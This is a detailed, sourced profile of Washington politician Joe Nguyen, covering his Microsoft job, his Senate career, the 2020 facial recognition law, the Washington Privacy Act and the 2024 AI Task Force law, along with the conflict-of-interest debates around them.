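# Joe Nguyen: career and views on technology policy, from Microsoft to the Washington State Senate and the Department of Commerce

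## From finance and Microsoft to the State Senate

Joe Nguyen, who also spells his name Nguyễn, has been president and chief executive of the Seattle Metropolitan Chamber of Commerce, a private business advocacy organization, since January 2026. The chamber represents about 2,500 companies and 750,000 workers, according to Tabafunda's 2026 profile of him in the Northwest Asian Weekly. Nguyen, a Democrat, sat in the Washington State Senate from January 2019 to January 2025 and then directed the state's Department of Commerce for most of 2025. In technology policy he is best known for sponsoring the first state law in the US to restrict government use of facial recognition, in 2020.

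Nguyen's current job contrasts with his early politics. He was a delegate for Bernie Sanders, and when he first ran for office, in 2018, he refused money from corporate political action committees. In September 2026 he told the chamber's annual meeting that the region could not pay for services, housing and transit without protecting its business economy (Cook, 2026, *You cannot fund compassion from an empty treasury*). Two months later, in *San Francisco is delivering, while Seattle is still deliberating*, Nguyễn (2026) called on Seattle's business community to get more involved in politics.

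### Finance, Expedia and Microsoft

Nguyen, the son of Vietnamese refugees, grew up in White Center and Burien, just south of Seattle. When he was a child, an accident left his father quadriplegic, and neighbors built the family a wheelchair ramp. He told that story in his 2018 and 2021 campaigns to explain why he wanted to serve.

Nguyen earned degrees in finance and humanities at Seattle University, where he was student body president for two terms. The university lists him in the class of 2006, though Ballotpedia's *Joe Nguyen* gives 2005. He then worked as an investment analyst at UBS. The fullest account of those years is Bloomberg Law's *AI State-Law Champ’s Influence Grows With Political Adaptation*, from August 2024, which relies largely on what he said himself. He learned to pitch clients with a spreadsheet and a story. The pay was fine, but he hated his life. In 2007 he went to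 Vietnam to bury his father and stayed with relatives who had very little and shared it freely. He quit UBS within weeks of returning. He moved to Expedia, and in 2013 to Microsoft, where he stayed until 2022.

Sources disagree on Nguyen's job title at Microsoft. His campaign announcement, reprinted in West Seattle Blog's *Joe Nguyen becomes second candidate to announce a run* (2018), and his first official Senate biography both use "Senior Manager". Seattle University's *Finding the Road to Service* (2025) uses "senior program manager", Bloomberg Law uses "project manager", and Vashon Beachcomber's *Nguyen, Braddock will vie for state Senate seat* (2018) calls him an "executive". "Executive" suggests someone who sets company policy, which a program manager does not do. Microsoft describes its business program managers as staff who organize people and processes, analyze data to guide business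 decisions, and get programs delivered. According to his campaign, Nguyen worked on job training for people who needed new skills.

He brought his work habits to Olympia, the state capital. As a new senator, he wrote a document that split a bill's path into 153 steps and marked where it could fail, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. He also likes to tell a story about a budget meeting on ferries where he took over a staff member's computer and built a working model in Excel in five minutes. Steve Hobbs, who chaired the meeting, told Bloomberg Law that he didn't remember the details clearly but did remember Nguyen standing out on technology.

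### How a senator could keep a job at Microsoft

Nguyen worked at Microsoft for roughly his first four years in the Senate, as state law allows. Washington's legislature meets for 105 days in odd-numbered years, when it writes the budget, and for 60 days in even-numbered years. The governor can add special sessions of 30 days. Most members do other work the rest of the year, and salaries reflect this. Legislators earned $48,731 when Nguyen took his seat, with a rise to $56,881 due in July 2020, according to The Daily Herald's *State panel bumps up pay for lawmakers, governor and judges*.

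The state code describes the legislature as "purposefully designed" to be part-time, so that people from all areas of life can take part. Legislators may hold other jobs, but that right does not guarantee them months of leave. A 2022 law requires state and local government employers to grant that leave, according to Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report HB 1927* (2022). It does not apply to private companies. Nguyen relied on Microsoft's own civic leave program, which he described in Vashon Beachcomber's *Joe Nguyen, newly elected to state senate, looks ahead* (2018).

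Legislators disagree about combining a part-time seat with another job. In KNKX's *Washington’s Legislature is part-time. But after ‘brutal sessions,’ some want change* (2026), Ed Orcutt, a Republican representative and forester, argued that returning to an ordinary job keeps members grounded. Bob Hasegawa, a Democratic senator and former truck driver, found the two jobs incompatible and gave up trucking. In his view, members need to be rich, willing to live poor, or "carried by some corporation" that will let them go for as long as needed. Nguyen's experience supports both views. He was the sort of newcomer a citizen legislature is supposed to attract, and he could afford to serve because a very large company held his job open. He was therefore writing technology law as a Microsoft employee, which drew objections once he took up facial recognition.

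### The 2018 race

Nguyen traces his interest in politics to Donald Trump's election in 2016 and to rhetoric about young immigrants that "felt personal". In 2017 a King County sheriff's deputy shot and killed Tommy Le, a young Vietnamese American man, in Burien. Nguyen joined a citizens' committee that advises the county's police oversight office. He also chaired the associate board of Wellspring Family Services, a nonprofit that works on family homelessness.

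Nguyen planned to wait two years for a possible opening in the state House. Then, in late March 2018, Senate Majority Leader Sharon Nelson announced her retirement (Associated Press, *Senate Majority Leader Sharon Nelson won’t seek re-election*, 2018). Nelson represented the 34th Legislative District, which covers West Seattle, White Center, Vashon Island and part of Burien. Nguyen entered the race about a month later, with an early endorsement from Hasegawa.

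Washington puts every candidate for a seat on one primary ballot and sends the top two to the November election, whatever their party. Eleven people ran in the primary. Shannon Braddock, deputy chief of staff to King County Executive Dow Constantine, was the favorite. Constantine, six county councilmembers and the Seattle Times supported Braddock, who raised nearly $100,000 to Nguyen's $47,194, according to Black in The Stranger, the progressive Seattle paper that endorsed Nguyen. Nguyen persuaded the local Democratic club to endorse both of them, which denied Braddock an advantage among the most engaged voters. He spent a few hundred dollars on Facebook ads aimed at particular ZIP codes. By his own account, he knocked on doors on all but two days of a four-month campaign. He expected to come second but led with 31.11 percent to Braddock's 24.66. Lois Schipper, who finished third with just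 under 10 percent, then endorsed him, as did US Representative Pramila Jayapal.

Record (2018) interviewed Nguyen for the West Seattle Blog before the general election, and he described a platform well to the left. He wanted single-payer health care or, if that proved out of reach, a joint effort with Oregon and California to negotiate lower drug prices. He called a capital gains tax "very realistic" and proposed pairing it with lower property and sales taxes and an end to the state's business tax for small and medium-sized firms. He argued that the holder of a safe Democratic seat had a duty to be bolder than other members. Asked how he differed from Braddock, he first cited his refusal to take corporate PAC money, saying that a candidate who promises to fight for the minimum wage should not accept funds from groups working against it.

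Nguyen and Braddock otherwise differed little on policy. Braddock also wanted universal access to health care and a fairer tax system, and added support for children from birth to five. West Seattle Blog (2018) judged the two "nearly identical" on the issues and attributed the difference between them to personal background. Seattle Transit Blog (2018) endorsed Nguyen for firm commitments on transit and housing, and found Braddock experienced but inclined to avoid stating positions directly. Braddock argued that experience in county government and backing from labor would make for a more effective senator.

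Nguyen won in November by 40,516 votes to 28,996, or 58.29 percent to 41.71, according to the final count in the Washington Secretary of State's *November 6, 2018 General Election Results* (2018). Profiles that still give his share as 57.4 percent are using the first count from election night. Some biographies, including a later one on the Senate Democrats' site, date the election to 2019, the year he took his seat. He was the first Vietnamese American in the state Senate and the first person of color to represent the 34th district.

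### Committees and laws outside technology

A Washington senator's influence depends heavily on committee posts, because most bills die in committee. Nguyen's posts changed little during his first four years in the Senate, then improved sharply in 2023, after Reuven Carlyle, chair of the Environment, Energy and Technology Committee, retired.

| Committee | 2019–2020 | 2021–2022 | 2023–2024 | What the post let him do |
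|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, Energy and Technology | Member | Member | Chair | Vote on technology, energy and climate bills; as chair, choose which ones got a hearing |
| Human Services | Vice chair | Vice chair | Member | Shape bills on cash aid and on people leaving prison |
| Rules | Member | Member | None | Help decide which bills reached the Senate floor |
| Transportation | Member | Member | None | Work on ferries and transit, a pressing matter for Vashon Island |
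| Ways and Means | None | None | Vice chair | Negotiate the state budget, about $70 billion |
| Joint Energy Supply and Energy Conservation | None | None | Member | Review energy supply alongside House members |

Much of his early legislation concerned poverty and policing. In 2020 the legislature passed his bill on Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the main cash aid program for poor parents. Families normally lose this aid after 60 months, but the new law let those without stable housing receive it longer.

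His 2021 police bill, SB 5055, dealt with officers' appeals of disciplinary action. Many union contracts let an officer appeal to an outside arbitrator, who can reduce the penalty or reverse a firing, so the outcome depends a good deal on who the arbitrator is. SB 5055 had the state's Public Employment Relations Commission appoint a roster of 9 to 18 arbitrators to hear all such cases, and publish their decisions in one place. A smaller measure from his first year, SB 5063, put prepaid postage on every ballot envelope. In a farewell letter that Washington Senate Democrats published in January 2025, Nguyen claimed a role in the Working Families Tax Credit and the Climate Commitment Act, the state's main law for cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

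Accounts of his effectiveness as a newcomer differ. GeekWire credited him with more wins than most freshmen, including some bills that "should have been dead". Bloomberg Law reported that he struggled at first to get much done. Manka Dhingra, then the Democratic deputy majority leader in the Senate, recalled telling him that his long floor speeches used up scarce time and that nobody was listening. Nguyen agreed about the speeches, and said he learned that hard work was not enough and that "you also have to play the game a bit". Both accounts could be true if the speeches came before the 153-step method, but GeekWire places the method at the very start, so some of this was probably embellished in retelling.

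### The 2021 run for King County Executive

In April 2021, days after the legislative session ended, Nguyen announced that he would run against Constantine, who was seeking a fourth term as King County Executive. The executive runs the county government, including transit, criminal justice, and programs for housing and homelessness. Nguyen had once served as a page, or student messenger, for Constantine in the legislature, and in 2018 he had beaten Constantine's aide.

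In his answers to Ballotpedia's candidate survey, Nguyen argued that homelessness had worsened in the six years since King County declared it an emergency, and that the county's own analysis showed it was missing its climate targets. He wrote that the solutions were known but the county lacked a leader willing to act on them. He also wanted free public transit. *Joe Nguyen, King County Executive, Washington*, a page from the progressive Vietnamese American group PIVOT, presented him as the person to carry out locally the laws he had helped pass in Olympia.

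Constantine, who had held the office for 12 years, ran on competence. Much of the political establishment supported him. Bayang (2021) listed early endorsements from Governor Jay Inslee, former governor Gary Locke, four labor unions, 13 of the county's mayors, and Sofia Aragon, a Burien councilmember who had run against Nguyen in the 2018 primary. Nguyen, who had never run a government of any size, replied that treating government experience as a requirement shuts out people of color who have had a harder time getting in.

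His criticism on climate was the stronger of the two because it relied on the county's own numbers. Homelessness was harder to blame on one official, since a county executive shares responsibility for it with the cities and the state and controls neither rents nor wages.

Constantine led the August primary by 51.9 percent to 32.6 and won in November by 54.7 to 44.4. Nguyen cut the gap from about 19 points to about 10. Turnout rose and three minor candidates dropped off the ballot, and he gained about 102,000 votes while Constantine gained about 71,000. Some of Nguyen's new voters may simply have wanted a change of executive, but more than 250,000 people voted for him, a first-term senator, over a three-term incumbent.

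### Re-election and national politics

The loss did not hurt Nguyen in his district, where he won a second Senate term in November 2022 with 86.1 percent of the vote against John Potter, a Republican. He left Microsoft the same year. His later income came from a job at Wellspring and his own consulting firm, whose main clients were Goodwill Industries International and a Seattle soap company. Together, the job and the firm brought in up to $260,000 a year, according to financial disclosures.

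In the summer of 2023 he also became president and chief executive of the AAPI Victory Fund, a super PAC in Washington, D.C. that backs Asian American candidates and their allies. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Before a special election for a New York congressional seat in February 2024, the fund paid for robocalls, social media ads and notices in ethnic newspapers that cast the Republican, Mazi Pilip, as an extremist. The Democrat, Tom Suozzi, won easily, though it is unclear how much the ads contributed. Nguyen said that better-known Democratic groups cannot go negative but that his fund was "not afraid" to.

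Nguyen's fundraising had changed since his 2018 campaign. In 2024 the fund took at least $750,000 from a group tied to the financier George Soros, and by then Nguyen was accepting corporate donations to his own campaigns too. The job also brought him closer to Vice President Kamala Harris, who hosted the fund at her official residence that May. In August he was a delegate to the convention that nominated her for president, and in December Governor-elect Bob Ferguson chose him to run the Department of Commerce.

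## Facial recognition and privacy: workable limits or industry-friendly law

Nguyen introduced Senate Bill 6280 in January 2020, at the start of his second legislative session, while he still worked at Microsoft. The bill set rules for state and local agencies that use facial recognition, software that identifies or matches people from images of their faces. Microsoft, which sells such software, lobbied for the bill. The Washington branch of the American Civil Liberties Union wanted government to stop using the technology, while the state's sheriffs and police chiefs thought the bill's requirements were too burdensome. The bill became law that March. A broader privacy bill that Nguyen co-sponsored failed to pass the same month.

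### What the law requires

*Chapter 43.386 RCW Facial Recognition* (Washington State Legislature, 2020), the law as it stands in the state code, sets out what a city police department must do if, for example, it wants to compare photos of unknown suspects with its own booking photos.

The department first files a notice of intent with the city council, stating what it wants the software for. It then writes an accountability report that names the product and vendor and describes what the software can do, including capabilities the department doesn't plan to use. The report must also cover how long the department will keep the data, how often the software produces false matches, and how it might affect civil liberties and marginalized groups. If independent testing puts the error rate above 1 percent, the department must explain how it will address the problem.

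Before finishing the report, the department takes public comments and holds at least three community meetings. It must "consider" the issues people raise, but it doesn't have to change anything. The council receives the final report and posts it online, but doesn't have to approve or reject it. The public must have the report at least 90 days before the department starts using the software, and the department updates it every two years. A department that already had a contract on July 1, 2021 could delay all of this until the contract came up for renewal.

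The department also trains its staff and requires the vendor to let outsiders test the software. If the tests show that it works materially worse for some groups, such as people of a particular race or gender, the vendor has 90 days to draw up and carry out a plan to reduce the difference. The law sets no minimum accuracy, and the department may keep using the software in the meantime.

If detectives have a still from a store camera that recorded a robbery last week, they can use facial recognition to compare it with the booking photos without a warrant. They can't do the same with a witness's sketch. A match alone does not give them probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest or search, so they need other evidence. If they charge someone, the department must tell the defendant before trial that it used the software.

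Police need a warrant to identify people in real time or close to it, and to track a particular person through public places over time, even in old footage. They also need one for "persistent tracking", which means following a face without knowing whose it is and either keeping its template for more than 48 hours or linking it to data that could identify the person. They can go ahead without a warrant in an emergency ("exigent circumstances"), and they need only a court order, which is easier to get, to find a missing person or identify a dead one. They may never use the software to record how people exercise their rights to speech, assembly or religion.

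Some early accounts made the law sound stricter than it is. GeekWire reported that police would need a warrant to use facial recognition in investigations, but the law doesn't require one for the robbery photo above. On the day of the signing, Washington Senate Democrats described the law as limiting the technology to evidence of serious crimes. The Senate committee's version limited surveillance in this way, but the final law does not.

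The law requires "meaningful human review" of decisions with serious consequences, such as those about housing, jobs, health care or criminal justice. A trained person with the power to change the decision must review or oversee it. The law doesn't specify how long that person should spend or what they should check.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the law. The chapter contains no penalties and no private right of action, which would let individuals sue over a breach. Bloomberg Law reported that only the state attorney general enforces the law, but no clause in the chapter assigns the attorney general that job. That description fits the separate Washington Privacy Act.

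### How the bill changed

The Senate passed SB 6280 by 30 votes to 18 on February 19, 2020. Seventeen Republicans voted no and two voted yes, according to Tenth Amendment Center's *Washington State Senate Passes Bill to End Ongoing Warrantless Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2020). On March 6 the House passed a much tougher version, 63 to 33, but the Senate refused to accept it. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020) describes the House version in detail.

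| | Senate committee, January | House, March 6 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council approval before use | No | Yes | No |
| Uses that need a warrant | Tracking a person over time | Any surveillance | Tracking over time, live identification, persistent tracking |
| Annual report on all use | Yes | Yes | No, only on warrants |
| Right to sue agencies | No | Yes, for court orders and legal fees | No |
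| Rules for private companies | No | Yes, with damages of at least $7,500 per violation | No |

Negotiators from the two chambers then drafted two compromises. The Senate did not adopt the first, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020). The second passed on March 12, the last day of the session, by 53 to 43 in the House and 27 to 21 in the Senate.

Governor Jay Inslee signed the bill on March 31 but vetoed a task force that would have studied the technology, because the budget had no money for it. The law took effect on July 1, 2021.

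### Regulate it or stop using it

Nguyen argued that agencies in Washington were already using facial recognition with few laws to restrain them. In a statement from Washington Senate Democrats, he said the companies behind it "don't care about the moral implications involved — they care about profit". He wanted to prevent harmful uses, such as tracking protesters, while keeping useful ones, such as finding a kidnapper. The legislature had considered a moratorium in 2019 but had not passed it, which left agencies with no limits. On this view, even a modest law would be better than waiting another year.

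The Senate votes support Nguyen's view of what could pass. The Senate rejected the House version and then the first compromise, and its margin for passing the bill fell from 12 votes in February to 6 in March. A moratorium would probably have failed there. Debra Entenman, a Democratic representative who had sponsored a three-year moratorium, accepted the final bill as "a sensible compromise" in Washington State House Democrats' *House and Senate reach agreement on facial recognition rules*.

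Nguyen oversold the testing rule, though, when he told GeekWire the law was "historic" because it made companies expose their underlying data. Vendors only have to provide a way to test the software, and the law specifically lets them withhold proprietary data.

The ACLU of Washington objected to the whole approach. It wanted a temporary ban so that the communities most exposed to surveillance could decide whether government should use facial recognition at all, before anyone decided how. It pointed to software that misidentifies women and people of color more often. Its other objection, which better testing doesn't answer, was that even perfectly accurate software would be dangerous because it would let the government follow whole populations.

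The group also wrote that an agency could ignore the bill's rules without consequence. It considered human review a poor safeguard because people tend to defer to a computer's output. Maria De-Arteaga, who studies human review at the University of Texas at Austin, similarly told Quartz that having a person involved guarantees nothing, and that much depends on their training and the time they have.

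The text of the law supports most of these criticisms. However, it requires a warrant or an emergency to identify people in a crowd live, so the ACLU overstated its case when it wrote that agencies could surveil whole crowds at stadiums and places of worship "without any restrictions". Police can still identify a person once from recorded footage without a warrant if they don't go on to track them.

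The Washington Association of Sheriffs and Police Chiefs opposed the bill as too restrictive, arguing that people have no expectation of privacy in public, so police shouldn't need a warrant to scan faces there. James McMahan, its policy director, also complained that officers would need a court order just to identify a missing or dead person. That is a fair practical complaint, though a judge who finds the information relevant can grant the order after hearing only from the police.

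There is little public evidence of how the law has worked since 2021. State agencies file their notices and reports with a state board, which must post them on the *Facial Recognition* page of WaTech, the state's technology agency. Cities and counties file with their own councils, and judges report warrants to the state courts administrator, so the law creates no single statewide account of its use. The vetoed task force might have provided one. Washington State's *Facial Recognition* (2023) shows that the state was still training agencies on the rules in late 2023, and the code as certified that September had no amendments to the original law. This confirms that the rules were still in force, but it is little evidence of whether police follow them.

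### A Microsoft employee and a Microsoft-backed bill

WIRED's *Microsoft Looms Over the Privacy Debate in Its Home State* (2020) opens with the bill's first hearing, where Ryan Harkins, a Microsoft policy director, testified in favor of it to a committee that included Nguyen. Nguyen told the magazine that his work on the issue came from concern about misuse and had nothing to do with his day job. He said he would love not to need the Microsoft job, but had three children and a mortgage. He added that the bill needed many votes besides his own, and that it put "more regulation and oversight over the tech industry".

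Some outlets went beyond alleging a conflict of interest and said that a Microsoft employee wrote the law. OneZero's *A Microsoft Employee Literally Wrote Washington's Facial Recognition Law* makes this claim in its headline, but the article shows only that Nguyen sponsored the bill. A sponsor introduces a bill and argues for it, but someone else often writes the text. Quartz made the same claim without giving any evidence.

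The evidence that Microsoft influenced the text is stronger. WIRED found that the facial recognition rules in the 2020 bills mostly matched suggestions the company had published in 2018. According to the ACLU of Hawaii, a Microsoft lobbyist was circulating a draft of SB 6280 there in late 2019, before Nguyen introduced it. ETCentric's *Washington Inks Facial Recognition Law Backed by Microsoft*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, adds that an Idaho legislator, Britt Raybould, asked the company for a draft and used it as a starting point. Bills in California, Maryland and South Dakota also copied parts of Washington's word for word. Microsoft clearly had the text early and probably helped shape it, but none of this reporting shows that Nguyen wrote it or that Microsoft told him to sponsor it.

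Nguyen had a conflict of interest whoever wrote the text, because he worked at Microsoft and sponsored the kind of rules it wanted, which would let governments keep buying facial recognition. The company was open about this. In Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*, its president, Brad Smith, thanked Nguyen and mentioned that he worked there. Other companies objected to parts of SB 6280, so calling it the industry's bill would be too simple. Motorola, which sells facial recognition systems, found the warrant rule too burdensome, and Axon, which makes police body cameras, worried that outside testing could expose trade secrets.

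In 2024 Nguyen, who still held Microsoft stock worth up to $29,999, again denied that the company had undue influence over him. He told Bloomberg Law that he had been neither "kumbaya" with technology companies nor their adversary, and that he had never discussed legislative business with his employers or clients. This appears to conflict with his 2020 statement to WIRED that he had met representatives of several large technology companies, including Microsoft, though he may have meant that he never discussed bills with his managers.

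### The Washington Privacy Act

The other bill, the Washington Privacy Act, would have let residents ask private companies to delete some of their personal data or stop selling it. Stores would have had to tell customers when they used facial recognition.

Reuven Carlyle, who then chaired the Environment, Energy and Technology Committee, led the effort and introduced the first version, SB 5376, in 2019 after meeting Smith. Microsoft helped draft it. The bill passed the Senate 46 to 1, according to Biometric Update's *Proposed Washington State facial recognition and data privacy law stalls in House*. House members then added a requirement that companies certify, before deploying their facial recognition, that it worked equally well for all skin tones and genders. Microsoft opposed the House version, and the bill failed.

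Nguyen had not sponsored the 2019 bill, but Carlyle recruited him for the second attempt. Carlyle told Bloomberg Law that Nguyen, as a Vietnamese American with a technology background, had "an enormous credibility", which helped answer critics on the left. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report 2SSB 6281* (2020) lists Nguyen second among the sponsors, after Carlyle. (Bloomberg Law calls the act SB 6291 and dates it to 2019, but the 2019 bill was SB 5376 and the 2020 bill was SB 6281.) The Senate passed the 2020 bill, and the House passed an amended version 56 to 41 on March 6, 2020. The two chambers could not agree on a final text. According to Orrick's *Tale of Two Acts* (2020), they disagreed mainly over whether residents could sue.

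Under the Senate's bill, only the attorney general could enforce the law. The attorney general's own office supported letting consumers sue as well, as did the ACLU and Norma Smith, a Republican representative who called the bill "corporate-centric". The technology industry has long opposed such lawsuits because they can lead to large damages, as in Illinois. That state's biometric privacy law allows up to $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. Its supreme court ruled in 2019 that people can sue without showing actual injury. In 2023 the court ruled that every scan counts as a separate violation, so a company that scans its workers' fingerprints every day could owe a ruinous sum.

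Nguyen said he had nothing against letting residents sue but saw no point in backing it when the technology companies were opposed. He had reasoned the same way about facial recognition, but this time it didn't work. Leaving out the right to sue kept Microsoft's support but lost the House's, and Washington got no general privacy law. A right to sue could pass in the state, since Washington's later My Health My Data Act, which covers health and biometric data, includes one.

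Industry lobbyists used the failed bill as a template in other states, and Virginia passed a law in 2021 that was "clearly modeled" on it, Keir Lamont of the Future of Privacy Forum told Bloomberg Law. Lamont traced at least 17 state privacy laws back to Olympia. Two consumer groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the US PIRG Education Fund, gave Virginia's law an F. Caitriona Fitzgerald, who helped write their report, said the law let companies do whatever they liked as long as they put it in their privacy policies.

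### Donations and pragmatism

Nguyen refused corporate money in his first campaign, but by 2023 he was taking it from technology companies. That year Microsoft gave him $1,000, as did the Entertainment Software Association and Isaac Kastama, a lobbyist tied to Amazon. Charter Communications gave $1,200, the most the law allows per four-year term. DoorDash and the Washington Technology Industry Association's PAC gave $600. Nguyen told Bloomberg Law that refusing such money had worked to his "detriment", because colleagues who accepted it took his refusal as a sign that he wasn't a team player.

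These sums are small and came three years after SB 6280, so they can't explain why he sponsored it. They matter more as a reversal of what he told voters in 2018.

People who worked with him disagree about whether he changed for the better. Carlyle saw him as a senator from the left of the party who had learned the value of "relationships and incrementalism and compromise". Marcy Bowers, who runs the Statewide Poverty Action Network, said "I kind of miss the new-to-the-legislature Joe" and wished he would push harder on a few things. Lorena González, legislative director at the ACLU of Washington, called him a very good progressive ally on policing, sentencing and taxes, but "much more pragmatic" on technology. González's account fits the timing best, because by his second year in office, well before he accepted Microsoft's donations, Nguyen was already sponsoring compromises that the company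 supported.

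## The AI Task Force: study before regulation

Nguyen's main AI law, Senate Bill 5838 of 2024, created the AI Task Force, a 19-member body in the state Attorney General's Office, to study the technology for two years and recommend legislation. The law set no rules for anyone who builds or uses AI. Nguyen sponsored it while he chaired the Environment, Energy and Technology Committee. A year earlier, the committee had declined to advance a bill that would have immediately regulated the use of AI in government decisions about individual people.

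### Bills on automated government decisions

The Association of Washington Cities explained in *Wait, what does this bill do...?* (2023) that courts may use software to estimate whether a defendant will skip bail, police may use it to decide where to patrol, and personnel departments may use it to screen job applicants. Senator Bob Hasegawa tried repeatedly to regulate such systems. Nguyen did not co-sponsor Hasegawa's 2021 bill or his 2023 bill.

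Hasegawa and three other senators sponsored the first bill, SB 5116 (Washington State Legislature, 2021). It stalled in the Ways and Means Committee in February 2022, before Nguyen joined that committee. The second, SB 5356, had eight sponsors and went to the committee Nguyen chaired, which heard it on February 15, 2023.

SB 5356 was an algorithmic accountability bill. According to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 5356* (2023), it would have required agencies to publish a report on each algorithmic system, tell people when a system affected them, explain the decision and let them appeal. An independent expert would have checked high-risk systems for accuracy and bias. Anyone injured by a serious breach could have sued for a court order and legal fees, a right that Nguyen's facial recognition law lacks.

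About 790 people and organizations registered in support of the bill and 19 against it, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *Another try at regulating Automated Decision Systems in Washington state (UPDATED)* (2023). The opponents included Governor Inslee's office, WaTech and two technology trade groups. The committee did not vote on the bill before that week's deadline, and the bill never advanced.

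Jon Pincus, who runs The Nexus of Privacy, had served on a state work group that studied these systems in 2021. Its members, who included agency officials, researchers and advocates, agreed on recommendations, but the agreement broke down once Hasegawa turned them into a bill. Pincus told Nguyen's committee that waiting would harm more people and make the systems more expensive to fix. The estimated cost of the first two years had already risen from $8.5 million for the 2021 bill to $23 million.

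As chair, Nguyen could have put SB 5356 to a vote, and Hasegawa had asked the committee to keep it alive. The bill probably would not have become law anyway, because Inslee's office opposed it and Inslee had vetoed funding the year before for a simple inventory of the systems.

### Nguyen's view of AI

In fall 2023 Nguyen testified to Connecticut lawmakers, who were working on limits on how private companies use automated decisions in areas such as housing and finance. A 21-member working group there had until February 1, 2024 to recommend policy, according to Hartford Business Journal's *Connecticut moving toward state regulation of AI use in private industry*.

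Nguyen said that AI, like many technologies, was neither "good nor bad" and that what mattered was how people used it, Bloomberg Law reported. He said legislatures were "fundamentally set up to solve yesterday's problems" and should avoid rules that stifle innovation. He mentioned the billions of dollars that Microsoft and Amazon invest in Washington and the well-paid jobs they provide. He also warned that enforcement would be the most important part of any bill, because "that's when the lawyers get involved and that's when things get expensive".

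James Maroney, the Connecticut senator leading the effort, told Bloomberg Law that Nguyen appeared at the suggestion of Jay Summerson, a senior director of government affairs at Microsoft. Nguyen said he did not recall ever meeting Summerson, and Microsoft did not comment. Both accounts could be true, since a lobbyist can recommend a witness without knowing him. Maroney's account shows that Microsoft considered Nguyen a useful witness, but not that the company told him what to say.

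In Washington Senate Democrats' *Task force proposed to study impacts of artificial intelligence* (2024), Nguyen said the legislature solves "yesterday's problems tomorrow" and noted that there were already more than 150 AI bills around the country. He used the legislature's slowness as a reason to study a new technology before writing rules that will soon be out of date. The same argument could support writing rules early, because two years of study would make a slow legislature even slower.

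When SB 5838 passed, Nguyen compared AI to fire, which can do both good and bad, and added that "the data we put into it is incredibly important", according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. This went further than his Connecticut testimony, because if the data can cause harm, the companies that build the systems bear some of the responsibility, and careful users can't prevent every problem.

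He told the Connecticut lawmakers that there were "important conversations" to be had about whether AI would cause large-scale job losses, but he didn't propose a policy. The text of SB 5838 is more specific about bias than his remarks about the bill. It warns that irresponsible use of AI could "further perpetuate bias and harm to historically excluded groups". A search of the coverage and official statements on SB 5838 found nothing from him on catastrophic risk, such as people losing control of advanced AI, though he may well have a view.

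### From 42 members to 19

By late 2023 Nguyen had set up an informal group of businesses and other interested parties to discuss AI. His committee also held a work session on December 1, where presenters included Microsoft and Salesforce, according to the Washington Retail Association's *WR takes part in Senate AI committee work session* (2023).

Attorney General Bob Ferguson then asked the legislature to create a formal AI task force. He wanted the state to embrace new technology while protecting people against what his office called "irresponsible use and unintentional consequences" when it announced the plan. Nguyen introduced the bill in the Senate, and Travis Couture, a Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House.

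The plan called for 42 members, down from about 72 in an earlier draft. GeekWire's *Can a 42-member AI task force get anything done?* described the risk of such a large group. A blockchain group of similar size that Washington set up in 2022 never formally met because too few members could attend at once. Nguyen said at the January hearing that the legislature usually struggles to fill such groups, but this time would "have to trim it down a little bit".

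Five business groups, including the Washington Technology Industry Association, asked for the task force to have fewer members, a larger share of seats for industry, more time, and a scope that did not "presuppose a regulatory framework". Nguyen's committee cut the membership to nine, all of them legislators, state officials or academics, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5838* (2024). Later amendments restored seats for business, labor and community groups, bringing the total to 19. Tribes, which were part of the 42-member plan, did not get a seat, so the Attorney General's Office set up a separate advisory group for them.

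The business groups got part of what they wanted on scope. The nine-member version directed the task force to propose "regulatory structures" that would require outside security testing of any AI system before its public release. The final law calls for "guidelines" and mentions such testing only for high-risk systems. But it added work on algorithmic discrimination, training data and possible new legal remedies.

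The groups had asked for a final report in late 2027, and Ferguson's original plan set a deadline of June 1, 2027, but the law moved it up to July 1, 2026. The sponsors would probably not have shortened the schedule if they had wanted to stall.

The Senate first passed the bill 31 to 18. The House passed an amended version 68 to 28 on February 29, 2024, and the Senate approved the changes 30 to 19 on March 4. Inslee signed the bill on March 18, and it took effect the same day.

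### What the law requires of the Task Force

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5838* (2024) gives four seats to legislators, one from each of the two largest caucuses in each chamber. The attorney general fills the other 15:

- Four go to the governor's office, the attorney general's office, WaTech and the state auditor.
- Four go to the technology industry, business associations, retail and hospitality.
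- Four go to community advocates, three of them for groups especially vulnerable to algorithmic bias and one for LGBTQ+ people.
- The other three go to a university expert, organized labor and public safety.

Technology company employees hold more seats than this list shows. Ryan Harkins, the Microsoft policy director who had testified for Nguyen's facial recognition bill, got a seat, and a Salesforce director holds the LGBTQ+ seat. The ACLU of Washington also has a member.

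The Task Force must identify high-risk uses of AI, recommend guiding principles, and examine effects on jobs, privacy, civil liberties and racial equity. It must also review existing law and look for ways to support innovation, including grants. The legislature doesn't have to act on its recommendations. The law set report deadlines of December 31, 2024, December 1, 2025 and July 1, 2026. The section that creates the Task Force expires on June 30, 2027.

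In October 2024, Task Force members elected Nguyen to a six-person leadership committee. He also joined the subcommittees on public safety and on industry, innovation, climate and energy. He was still a member that December when the Task Force adopted its first recommendation, which the Washington State Attorney General's Office published in the *Inaugural Report of the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024).

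Nguyen left the Task Force during 2025, according to the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force (2025), which gives no exact date. His seat belonged to the Senate's Democratic caucus, so he presumably gave it up when he left the Senate that January. Senator Marko Liias now holds it. Nguyen had no part in the ten recommendations the Task Force has adopted since he left.

### Did studying AI delay regulation?

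Some critics argued that a task force could slow regulation, because legislators can put off a hard vote while they wait for a report. Changlin Li of the AI Safety Awareness Group in Seattle raised a similar concern at the first meeting, in July 2024, saying that with AI "we must think in months and weeks", according to the Washington Examiner's *Attorney General's AI Task Force holds its first meeting*. Critics had good reason to worry, since the state's 2021 work group had reached agreement and no law followed.

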